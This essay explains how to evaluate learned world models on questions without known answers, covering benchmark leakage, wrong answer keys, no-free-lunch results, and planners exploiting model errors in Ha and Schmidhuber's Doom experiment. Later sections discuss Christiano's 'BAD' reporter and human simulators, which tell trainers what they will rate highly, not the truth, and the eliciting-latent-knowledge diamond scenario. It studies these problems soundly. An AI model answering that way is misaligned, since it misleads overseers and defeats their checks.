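# Evaluating a learned world model beyond the questions with known answers

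## Learned world models and the questions put to them

A learned world model is a model trained on data to represent the state of some part of the world and how that state changes. Engineers build such models so that a robot or a game-playing program can test an action in the model before taking it. Something similar may also form inside networks that weren't designed for this purpose, including language models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds, and finds no consensus today on what a world model is or what it should predict. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) reports the same disagreement and adopts a working definition: an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and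 the rules by which those states change.

For someone who wants to ask it questions, a world model consists of a state, a rule and a readout. The state is the set of facts about the world at one moment that determine what can happen next. In chess, that means the position of every piece, plus a few facts that aren't visible on the board, such as whose turn it is and whether a king has moved (a king that has moved can no longer castle). The rule determines how the state changes, for example when a player moves a rook. The readout turns the state into something a person can use, such as a picture of the board, a list of legal moves, or a yes or no answer to whether White is in check.

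*OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual probabilistic definition of a world model. The transition model, p(s′ | s, a), is the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. The observation model, p(o | s), is the probability of seeing o when the state is s. The usual definition also includes a reward model, which matters mainly to people training an agent to act. States and observations need separate models because an agent rarely sees the whole state. For example, a robot's camera can't show what is behind a closed cupboard door, so the robot has to keep an estimate of what is there and revise it as new images arrive.

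The Shanghai team also points out that one internal model can feed several readouts, such as pixels for one user and coordinates for another. This complicates testing because a wrong answer can come from a bad state, rule or readout, and testers cannot tell which from the answer alone.

### Explicit and implicit world models

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models from implicit ones. An explicit model has a dynamics component that an engineer can run by itself. In Oh's generic version, an encoder compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a compact state. A recurrent component keeps track of what has happened so far, so the model still represents an object after it leaves the frame. The dynamics component then samples the next state from a probability distribution, and a decoder turns that state into a predicted image. Repeating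 this process without new observations produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of events.

Google DeepMind's Genie 4 is a current model built to simulate environments. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced it in October 2026 as a real-time, interactive world simulation with sound and physics. Three weeks later, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it. But convincing video is weak evidence of what a model tracks internally. Gupta and Pruthi distinguish generating plausible video from tracking states internally, and the Shanghai team notes that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures while losing hidden state.

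A network trained for another task may contain an implicit world model. The network is usually a sequence model, which learns to predict the next symbol in a string of words, chess moves or driving directions without being given a board or a map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain the appeal with an example that they then test on the streets of Manhattan. If a network trained on turn-by-turn directions from many trips recovers the world behind them, it contains a street map that nobody drew. They assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which suits a board game or a street grid much better than a conversation.

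Researchers disagree about whether large language models contain world models. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the view that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained on it learns a usable, compressed representation of that world. The essay contrasts this with the view of researchers including Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who attribute the models' success largely to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised data. Both views could be partly right, since one network could track the state of a chess game but rely on memorised fragments for tax law, so the question probably has to be asked separately for each domain.

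Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output, and researchers search them for traces of a state. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, often to get it to answer a kind of question that its first training did not cover.

### The ordinary test

Evaluators usually judge a model, whatever its internal structure, by asking it known-answer questions, whose correct answers they have or can get independently of the model. For example, an evaluator with records of 100,000 chess games might set aside 10,000 at random and train the model on the rest. She then gives the model the first part of each held-out game and asks for the next move. The model's score is the share of its answers that match the recorded moves.

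Even here she must decide whether to count only the move the player actually made as a match, or any legal move. Vafa and colleagues describe earlier work on board games that used the more lenient standard, measuring how often the model's top prediction was a legal move. Both measures are called next-token accuracy, where a token is one symbol in the sequence.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the whole procedure one simple trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the rest. The split is meant to stop models from scoring well by memorisation. A model that had only memorised its 90,000 training games would do well in familiar openings, but would have no stored moves to use once a game differed from those it had seen.

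The quantity the evaluator is after is the average error over every example she might have drawn, not only the ones in her file. If x is a question, y its correct answer, f(x) the model's answer and l a measure of how bad the mistake is, that quantity is

R = E[ l(x, y, f(x)) ],

where the average E runs over the distribution P from which the examples come. Nobody can calculate R exactly, as the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains, because nobody has the formula for P or an endless supply of examples. The evaluator therefore estimates it from n held-out examples:

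(1/n) Σ l(xᵢ, yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Every term in that sum contains a y, so a question whose y is unknown adds no term. The score therefore doesn't depend on how well the model would answer that question.

### Questions without an answer key

An unknown-answer question is one whose correct answer the evaluator does not have when the model answers. The answer may still become available later, in ways that differ a good deal from question to question.

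Some questions can be checked by waiting, such as whether a machine will break tomorrow or where Mars will be in the sky a year from now. The evaluator records the model's answer and marks it once the outcome is known. This works well for short horizons, but a forecast about 2050 can't be marked in time to help anyone who has to decide now whether to rely on the model.

Other questions take money or labour to answer. Someone can take a machine apart to find out whether a component has damage that no outside inspection would reveal, and finding out whether a new drug lowers blood pressure takes a clinical trial. An evaluator with a limited budget can still pay to answer a small random sample of such questions, which then become known-answer questions.

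Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Even if nobody knows the prime factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with that number. Similarly, a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. In these cases, the model proposes an answer and the evaluator can check it without an answer key. A failed check is less informative than a successful one because it rules out only one proposal and usually leaves the right answer unknown.

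That leaves questions nobody can check, such as what another person is thinking or what would have happened otherwise. Oh reproduces a table, based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that helps show where checking becomes impossible. The lowest level holds questions of association, P(y | x), such as how likely a disease is given a symptom, which we can answer by counting cases. The next level holds questions of intervention, P(y | do(x)), such as whether taking aspirin will relieve a headache. An experimenter can test this by giving aspirin to randomly chosen people and comparing them with the rest. The top level holds counterfactuals, P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. An example is whether aspirin stopped a particular person's headache. That person took the pill, so nobody can observe what would have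 happened without it. A trial on other people yields a rate, which is evidence about that headache but doesn't settle the question.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, made a related distinction between accessible and inaccessible information. His example is a model that is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. Its trainers can check each prediction by waiting for Alice to speak. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, because her thoughts help to explain her words. But it was trained to produce her words, and if someone asked it what she was thinking, nobody could check the answer. The trainers can get at that information only indirectly, by asking the model what Alice would say under various conditions.

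Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* repeats further pairs of examples from Christiano. The figure on a financial statement is accessible, but how much money there really is may not be. A person can check whether she is coughing, but checking what her immune system is doing is much harder. Whether an argument convinces people is accessible in a way that its correctness is not.

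Christiano describes two ways information can become accessible. The simpler is direct checking, in which a person verifies the claim herself, using other information she can already access. He grants that this is a matter of degree, but for simplicity he asks only whether anyone could test the claim even once during training. By that standard, many of the questions above that take substantial resources to answer are accessible, provided someone commits those resources.

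The other route is transfer. If the simplest model that supplies some accessible fact also supplies a further fact, the further fact counts as accessible too. Suppose engineers train a model to predict the next minute, hour or day, and the simplest model that does this well is a faithful physical simulation. If the same simulation can also run for a year, its predictions for that year count as accessible. Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set closed under checking and transfer, meaning that neither route leads from inside the set to anything outside it.

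Christiano called transfer dicey and did not know whether it would make long-range predictions accessible. He thought transfer was unlikely for Alice's thoughts. Even if the simplest model of her speech contains a good model of her mind, putting that model into words takes extra machinery, and training to predict her speech does not reward building it.

Christiano counts a fact as accessible by transfer if the model's answer about it is right, or at least provides real evidence. A model that outputs 100 kilograms for Neptune's weight has not made that weight accessible. Transfer can therefore succeed without anyone being able to confirm it, and an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell good transfer from bad. This problem accounts for most of the difficulty in trusting a model on questions with unknown answers.

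What people can check changes over time, and Neptune is an example. The planet is too faint for the naked eye, and astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to explain a latent variable, a fact that affects what someone observes but that she cannot observe directly. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until September 1846, when Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In the paper's causal diagrams, an arrow into a decision represents information available to the person deciding, so Galle's telescope added an arrow. It also let astronomers check their inference, which was very nearly right.

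This offers little comfort, because the astronomers' hypothesis was simple enough to write down and argue over. Christiano worried more about the counterpart of human intuition, a large tangle of learned judgements supported only by a long record of good predictions. A model may also make better estimates than a person who has data from the same instruments. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The true size and shape of the objects around the drone are latent for both, but the drone's system may estimate them much better because the operator cannot make sense of the laser points.

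Developers cannot base training feedback directly on a variable that is latent for them, and what they reward instead shapes the answers they get. Flint imagines a society that has machine learning but does not know Newton's laws. Its engineers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network predicts well, and the engineers also want it to describe the law behind the motion. They have no known law to compare its descriptions with, so they reward descriptions that are short and sound plausible. A network that describes the law honestly might earn that reward, but so might a human simulator, which gives whatever answer the person checking would believe.

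## Working out what a score on known answers proves

In Flint's imagined society, anyone with a telescope can check the planetary positions the network predicts, though nobody can check its account of planetary motion. A long run of correct predictions is the natural reason to trust the network. How far to trust it depends mostly on how the evaluator got her questions.

### The sampling bound

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 known-answer questions and it gets all of them right. Its true error rate (R in the notation above, counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one) is probably not exactly zero, since a model that makes one mistake in every 10,000 questions would usually pass this test too. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 1,000 right answers in a row is

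(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

A model with a true error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake. A model with a higher error rate would do so less than one time in twenty, so after a perfect score the evaluator can give 0.3% as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n questions without a mistake, the bound is approximately 3/n. If the model gets 10 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the observed error rate is 1% and the upper bound rises to about 1.7%.

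The 95% describes the evaluator's method. If she tests many models this way, she should expect her bound to be too low for at most one in twenty of them. It isn't the probability that this particular model is good, because that probability also depends on what she had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation assumes that she chose the model before seeing its score on these questions. Someone who tests 500 models, each with a true error rate of 0.3%, should expect about 25 perfect scores and can't use them to tell which model is best.

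It also assumes that she draws the test questions independently, and in the same way as the questions the model will face in use. This condition is much harder to meet. Suppose a hospital tests a model on adult patients only, and a fifth of the patients it then uses the model for are children. The test limits the error rate on adults to 0.3% but puts no limit on the error rate for children, which could be as high as 100%. The bound on the overall error rate is therefore

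0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 20.2%.

Testing more adults hardly helps. A million correct answers about adults would shrink the first term almost to nothing and leave the bound at 20%. This is a worst case, and the model may do just as well on children. But to say so, the hospital needs either some test questions about children or a reason to think that success with adults carries over. (Keeping a whole kind of question out of training, then testing on it, can supply some evidence of that sort.)

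### How questions come to have answers

An evaluator can only mark questions with known answers, and these tend not to be a fair sample of the questions the model is used to answer.

Questions with known answers are mostly about the past. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, consists of bugs and feature requests that developers had already resolved in public software projects. People who rely on a coding model use it for problems that nobody has solved yet.

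Questions with known answers also tend to take little work to settle. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The organisers asked experts for problems related to current research, with solutions that were known, simple to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. These criteria excluded ongoing work the experts meant to publish soon, and the organisers advised contributors to publish any important result directly. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

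Chandra and colleagues found it easier to construct hard calculations with checkable answers in quantum field theory than in other fields. They also recruited experts they knew, which skewed the mix of problems further. They point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in her research, after deciding which theory to study and what question to ask about it. The best agent they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex software, solved 49 of the 50 problems, which is strong evidence about its ability at the calculating stage. Their only evidence about choosing good problems is their impression that current agents lack physicists' taste.

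Agreement among experts is another filter. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited it and repaired flawed questions only in fields where reviewers could reliably settle the correct answer, such as mathematics and chemistry. It moved 689 questions to an "uncertain" set, including some that experts still disagreed on and some that needed expertise the reviewers lacked. Setting these questions aside is sensible, but an evaluator who then uses only the certified questions has removed many of the cases where a user would most want to know how the model behaves.

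People also tend to discuss the questions that have answers, and those discussions end up in training data. A model can therefore draw on memorised material for these questions, but not for a question that nobody has written about. Chandra and colleagues reran every agent without web access, and GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems. Some of these depended on detailed formulas from the literature, and the researchers concluded that the leading models had memorised large parts of it.

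Most of this selection probably makes the model look better than it is, though selection can also make it look worse. Humanity's Last Exam selected especially hard questions, so a low score there understates how well a model does on ordinary ones. The sampling bound doesn't apply in either case, because the questions aren't a random sample of those that come up in use.

### Test answers in the training data

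Sometimes the training data contains the test itself. Holding out test data guards against memorisation only if the answers stay out of the training data, and developers who train on text from much of the web have trouble ensuring this.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured the problem in four public base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with their answers, although none of these were in the input. A question counted as leaked only if the output matched the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

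By that strict standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In one case it reproduced a typo from the original. It also leaked 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the maths problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

When all leaked questions were marked wrong, the ERNIE model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. The average for DeepSeek's model fell by only 1.5 points. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score dropped from 100 to 3.7.

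That last figure doesn't estimate how well the model can program, since the model may be able to solve problems it has also memorised. The exact-match rule errs in the other direction, because it misses paraphrases and anything the model memorised but didn't write out. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the measured leakage for the same model was only 6.1%, probably because the reference solutions differ. So the measurement shows that many test answers were in the training data, but not what the score would have been without them.

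Leakage also affects finished assistants. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorized material, with up to 15 attempts per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the fix and the description when given only a task's identification number.

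Another way to look for memorisation is to change familiar questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier experiment of this kind on 89 coding tasks, with altered requirements or starting code and tests updated to match. The success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, so it is weaker evidence of memorisation than a recited answer.

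An evaluator who can identify the leaked questions can discard them and recompute the bound. If 300 of her 1,000 questions leaked and the model answered the other 700 correctly, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.4%, provided those 700 are still a fair sample. If she can't tell which questions leaked, a perfect score gives her no bound.

### Mistakes in the answer key

GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 only after experts corrected some of the reference solutions. Chandra and colleagues initially thought it had got several more problems wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answers were right in every case. The one problem it still failed, which no agent solved, asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve.

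Humanity's Last Exam has had much more serious problems with wrong answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported an audit by the research company FutureHouse, which compared the answers with published literature. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

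Zhai and colleagues audited the whole exam and certified 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood and another 1,143 after revision. Some revisions fixed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the marking, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. The models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where the problem or the answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

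In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) also gave specialists 98 of the exam's physics questions, one specialist per question. Every attempt at these questions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The specialists attributed 86 of the 98 cases to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the automatic marking and only 8 to the model's own mistakes.

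The audit could only raise the score, because it rechecked only rejected answers. When a wrong answer matches a wrong key, the marker accepts it and the reviewer never sees it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, for example, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, including some whose tests let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. To measure mistakes in both directions, an evaluator has to recheck a random sample of accepted answers as well as rejected ones.

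A faulty key also limits how high a model can legitimately score. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, the same as a model that gets 5% of the questions wrong and is marked against a perfect key. A score above the limit means that the model has had access to the key or has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it, as a human simulator would. OpenAI's researchers first noticed the leakage in SWE-bench Verified in a similar way, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that they had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the option from the software's release notes.

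The physicists could settle their disagreements with GPT-6 Astra by redoing the calculations. When a question has no known answer, there may be no calculation to redo, and then a disagreement between the model and the experts doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even with a fair sample, no leaks and a perfect answer key, the evaluator has no evidence about the kinds of question she didn't sample unless she assumes some connection between them and the ones she did. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem describes what happens if she assumes nothing.

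*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner tastes six kinds and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty, which leaves four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case. Its average error over the four cases is one half, and this is true of every learner, including one that predicts the opposite of each pattern it has seen.

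The general theorem extends this result to any finite set of yes-or-no questions. A target function assigns a correct answer to every question. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on questions outside its training data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that, under this average, no classifier can do better than random guessing on points it hasn't seen.

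Wolpert (1996) concluded in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that a low observed error rate, a large training set and a learner of limited flexibility don't together guarantee a low error rate on unseen inputs, even with high probability. He also showed that, averaged over all possible target functions, choosing the algorithm with the worst score on held-out data works as well as choosing the one with the best.

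The theorem depends on the very strong assumption that all target functions count equally. This makes every unseen answer an independent coin toss, so the answers already seen carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Suppose the model's 1,000 correct answers were to yes-or-no questions it had never seen. The equal-counting assumption implies that its success was pure luck, like tossing 1,000 heads in a row, and that we should expect it to get half of the next 1,000 wrong, which hardly anyone would believe.

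The same example shows why the theorem doesn't contradict the sampling bound. The bound limits how often an evaluator will draw such a lucky sample, whatever the target function is. The theorem takes the results as given and describes what they imply about the remaining questions if every possible set of answers to those questions is equally likely.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that he uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. But he warns that a non-uniform distribution doesn't by itself justify a particular algorithm, since it might suit a different one. Anyone who favors an algorithm still has to argue that it fits the problems it will be used on.

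Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard methods are better justified than this suggests, because the methods don't rely on data alone. The user also gives them a class of hypotheses, and learning theory can show that the method will do about as well as the best hypothesis in that class. This defence seems right to me, but it leaves the user responsible for choosing a suitable class.

The theorem means that the hospital needs a reason other than the adult scores, such as shared physiology, to trust the model on children. It gives no reason to expect the model to fail on them. A neural network's inductive bias also determines how it extends what it learned from adults, correctly or not.

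### When a planner picks the questions

In all of this, a person has chosen the questions. A robot that plans with a world model instead uses the model to predict how well each of many possible plans would turn out, then carries out the plan with the highest rating. The model's accuracy on that plan is what matters, and the plan may have come top because the model's rating was too high.

Suppose a planner picks the plan that the model rates highest out of 1,000 equally good plans. Each rating is the plan's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the model has no bias. The top-rated plan is the one with the largest error, and its rating exceeds its true value by about 3.2 on average. The average excess is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 4.9 with a million, so searching more plans makes the overrating worse.

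Planning can still find a good plan, even though the plan it picks is overrated. If the plans' true values vary with the same standard deviation as the errors, the top-rated of 1,000 plans is on average about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and its rating is too high by about the same amount.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. A flaw might affect one plan in 1,000 and add 100 points to its rating. A test on 1,000 random plans has a 37% chance of missing the flaw, and the flaw's 0.1% error rate is well within the 0.3% bound. But a planner that considers 10,000 plans will almost certainly come across an affected one and choose it.

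In a well-known early example, *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. Then they used an evolutionary search to find a controller, a very small program with 1,088 adjustable numbers, that survived as long as possible inside the learned model. They put the controller into the real game only after this search.

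In early runs, the search produced controllers that cheated. They moved so that the simulated monsters never fired, or so that fireballs went out as they were forming. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as exploiting a flaw in the world model to win the modelled version of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a controller usually fails in the real game because it reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They had also made cheating easier by giving the controller access to the model's internal state, which is a little like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

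The main remedy in *World Models* was to add randomness. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model samples the next state. The table gives the paper's reported average survival times, with standard deviations, for controllers trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score inside the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
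| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random moves score about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the model did slightly worse than chance outside it. The best controller in the real game had one of the lowest scores in the model. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters didn't fire whatever the controller did. The gap between the scores there arose because the model left out the danger completely, and the controller didn't need to find a trick to score well. An evaluator still can't detect the problem from the score inside the model.

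A temperature of 1.15 made the model harder to exploit and produced a controller that beat the best published score at the time, 820. But learning that 1.15 was the right setting required trying the controllers in the real game, which isn't possible for someone planning for a situation that can't be tested in advance.

Ha and Schmidhuber also discuss having the model estimate its own uncertainty, so that a planner can avoid plans whose ratings are doubtful. They judged that this helps to some extent but doesn't fully solve the problem, and it can't help where the model is both wrong and confident. For harder tasks, they proposed repeating a cycle in which the controller plays the real game, the model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again inside the improved model, until the controller succeeds. This corrects the model in the places the controller goes, where random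 recordings help least, and it requires collecting new known answers at every round.

### Testing robots in learned simulators

Engineers now use much better world models to compare robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Real trials are slow and expensive, so engineers run each policy inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each movement. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the usual way to judge the video model. Engineers record each policy's success rate in the model and on the real robot, then calculate how closely the two rates agree across policies.

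The agreement can be very good. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies and found a correlation of 0.989 between its results and a leaderboard based on real robots, using 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. With only eight policies, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.94 to just under 1 on the usual assumptions, which is still high. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 on its own set of policies. It used 20 real trials per policy, so the real success rates are uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points.

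However, correlation can hide a consistent error. If a simulator added 20 points to every policy's success rate, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the real results but all be 20 points too high. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it compared made tasks easier for the policies than they really were. *PlayWorld* describes a likely cause, called hallucinated success, in which the predicted video shows the robot completing a task that the real robot would have failed. World models seem to be generally weak at simulating contact between objects. The model in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) could reproduce a robot arm's movements accurately and rank policies correctly, but had difficulty producing realistic interaction with objects.

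Errors can also grow at the top of the range, where the choice between policies matters most. *PrimeSim* (2026) took eight policies with success rates between 29.3% and 85.0%, and ran each from the same 300 starting points in a conventional hand-built simulator and in two learned ones. PrimeSim's own model put all eight in the right order, with an average gap of 2.8 points. The other learned model had a correlation of 0.91, which sounds respectable, yet it underrated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. (The standard of truth here was the hand-built simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how either model compares with a physical robot.)

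These studies support using a learned simulator to rank policies on tasks like the ones it was tested on. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations between simulated and real-robot results, but all its starting positions came from the simulator's training distribution. Its policies were trained to imitate real-world data, and PrimeSim's were frozen before the comparison, so no policy in either experiment could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A developer who trains a policy inside the simulator, or picks the best of several thousand there, needs new trials of the resulting policy on a real robot.

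## Why the simplest model that fits may answer strangely elsewhere

For any set of answered questions, many models get every answer right but give different answers to other questions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. Call a stone grue if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be blue.

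Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" needs a date only because we start with the words "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't make the word a trick. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Hardly anyone expects blue emeralds in 2031, but the emeralds examined so far can't be the reason, since they support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.

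### Two causal models of the same records

Causal questions raise the same problem without any odd vocabulary. Suppose a model learns from records of two yes-or-no facts, X and Y. Each is 1 half the time, and the two agree 80% of the time:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X may cause Y, with a fair coin setting X and Y taking the same value with probability 0.8. Or Y may cause X in the same way. Both models produce this table, so they give the same answer to every question about association. For example, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.8 in both.

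Now someone sets X to 1 by hand. If X causes Y, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X doesn't affect Y, and the probability stays at 0.5. With a million more records, we could measure the 80% agreement more precisely, but we still couldn't choose between the models.

The range is wider still if some hidden fact may influence both X and Y. In half of the records X was already 1, and these contribute 0.4 to the probability that Y is 1. In the other half X was 0, so nobody saw what Y would have been if X had been 1, and these could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The records therefore allow any answer between 0.4 and 0.9.

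The causal hierarchy theorem shows that this example is typical. For almost every causal model (all but a set of measure zero), another model agrees with it on every association question but disagrees on some intervention question. Likewise, the answers to all intervention questions almost never determine the answers to all counterfactual questions. A perfect score on association questions is therefore not enough to show that a model would get interventions right. The evaluator also needs experimental data or an assumption about the causes, such as that Y comes later than X and so can't cause it.

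### Description length and the simplicity prior

A learner has to settle on one of the models that fit, and the traditional advice is to prefer the simplest. Description length makes this precise. Fix a programming language U, and let |p| be the length of a program p in bits. The description length of a behaviour b is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(b) = min { |p| : U(p) = b }.

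A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its description length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 10 more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. In any ordinary language, "all emeralds are grue" is longer than "all emeralds are green" because a program for it has to include the date and the second colour. The two causal models are mirror images and have practically the same length, so simplicity doesn't help to choose between them.

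Goodman's point about vocabulary applies to programs too. Description length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can reverse which of two hypotheses is shorter. A program in one language can always begin with a translator for another, so the change in length is limited, but the translator may be thousands of bits long. Enough data will outweigh a difference of that size if the hypotheses make different predictions about the data, but not if they agree on everything the learner will see in training.

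The length of a rule for answering questions depends on what the learned world model already represents. The rule can refer briefly to anything the model represents, but anything else has to be built from scratch. Much of the argument about honest answers depends on which rule is shorter by this measure.

### Three models of Alice

Christiano worked through the problem in 2020 with a model, M, that predicts what Alice will say and reports only accessible facts. The model people want, M\*, is somewhat longer than M because it adds the machinery for putting Alice's thoughts into words.

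Trainers can easily rule out M alone by rewarding correct answers to checkable questions and consistent, plausible answers to the others, because M cannot give plausible answers about Alice's thoughts. A third model, which Christiano called BAD, is harder to rule out. BAD responds to each question with the answer it predicts its trainer would rate most highly. It can use M's machinery to make this prediction, because trainers' ratings are accessible facts.

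If M is weak, BAD will do worse than M\* because it often mispredicts what the trainers will accept. As M improves, this disadvantage disappears. BAD can give the true answer wherever the trainers would catch a false one, and a convincing answer everywhere else. Christiano concluded that by the time the models reach human level, BAD should score at least as well as M\*. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainers, BAD will score better.

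### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, developed the problem with an imaginary security system guarding a diamond. The vault has a camera and many mechanical devices, which an AI system operates. Its predictor uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the rest of the video. Its planner considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

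Some sequences produce a good video even though the diamond disappears. A thief might leave a fake in its place, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft in some way, because the theft affects what the camera will show. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

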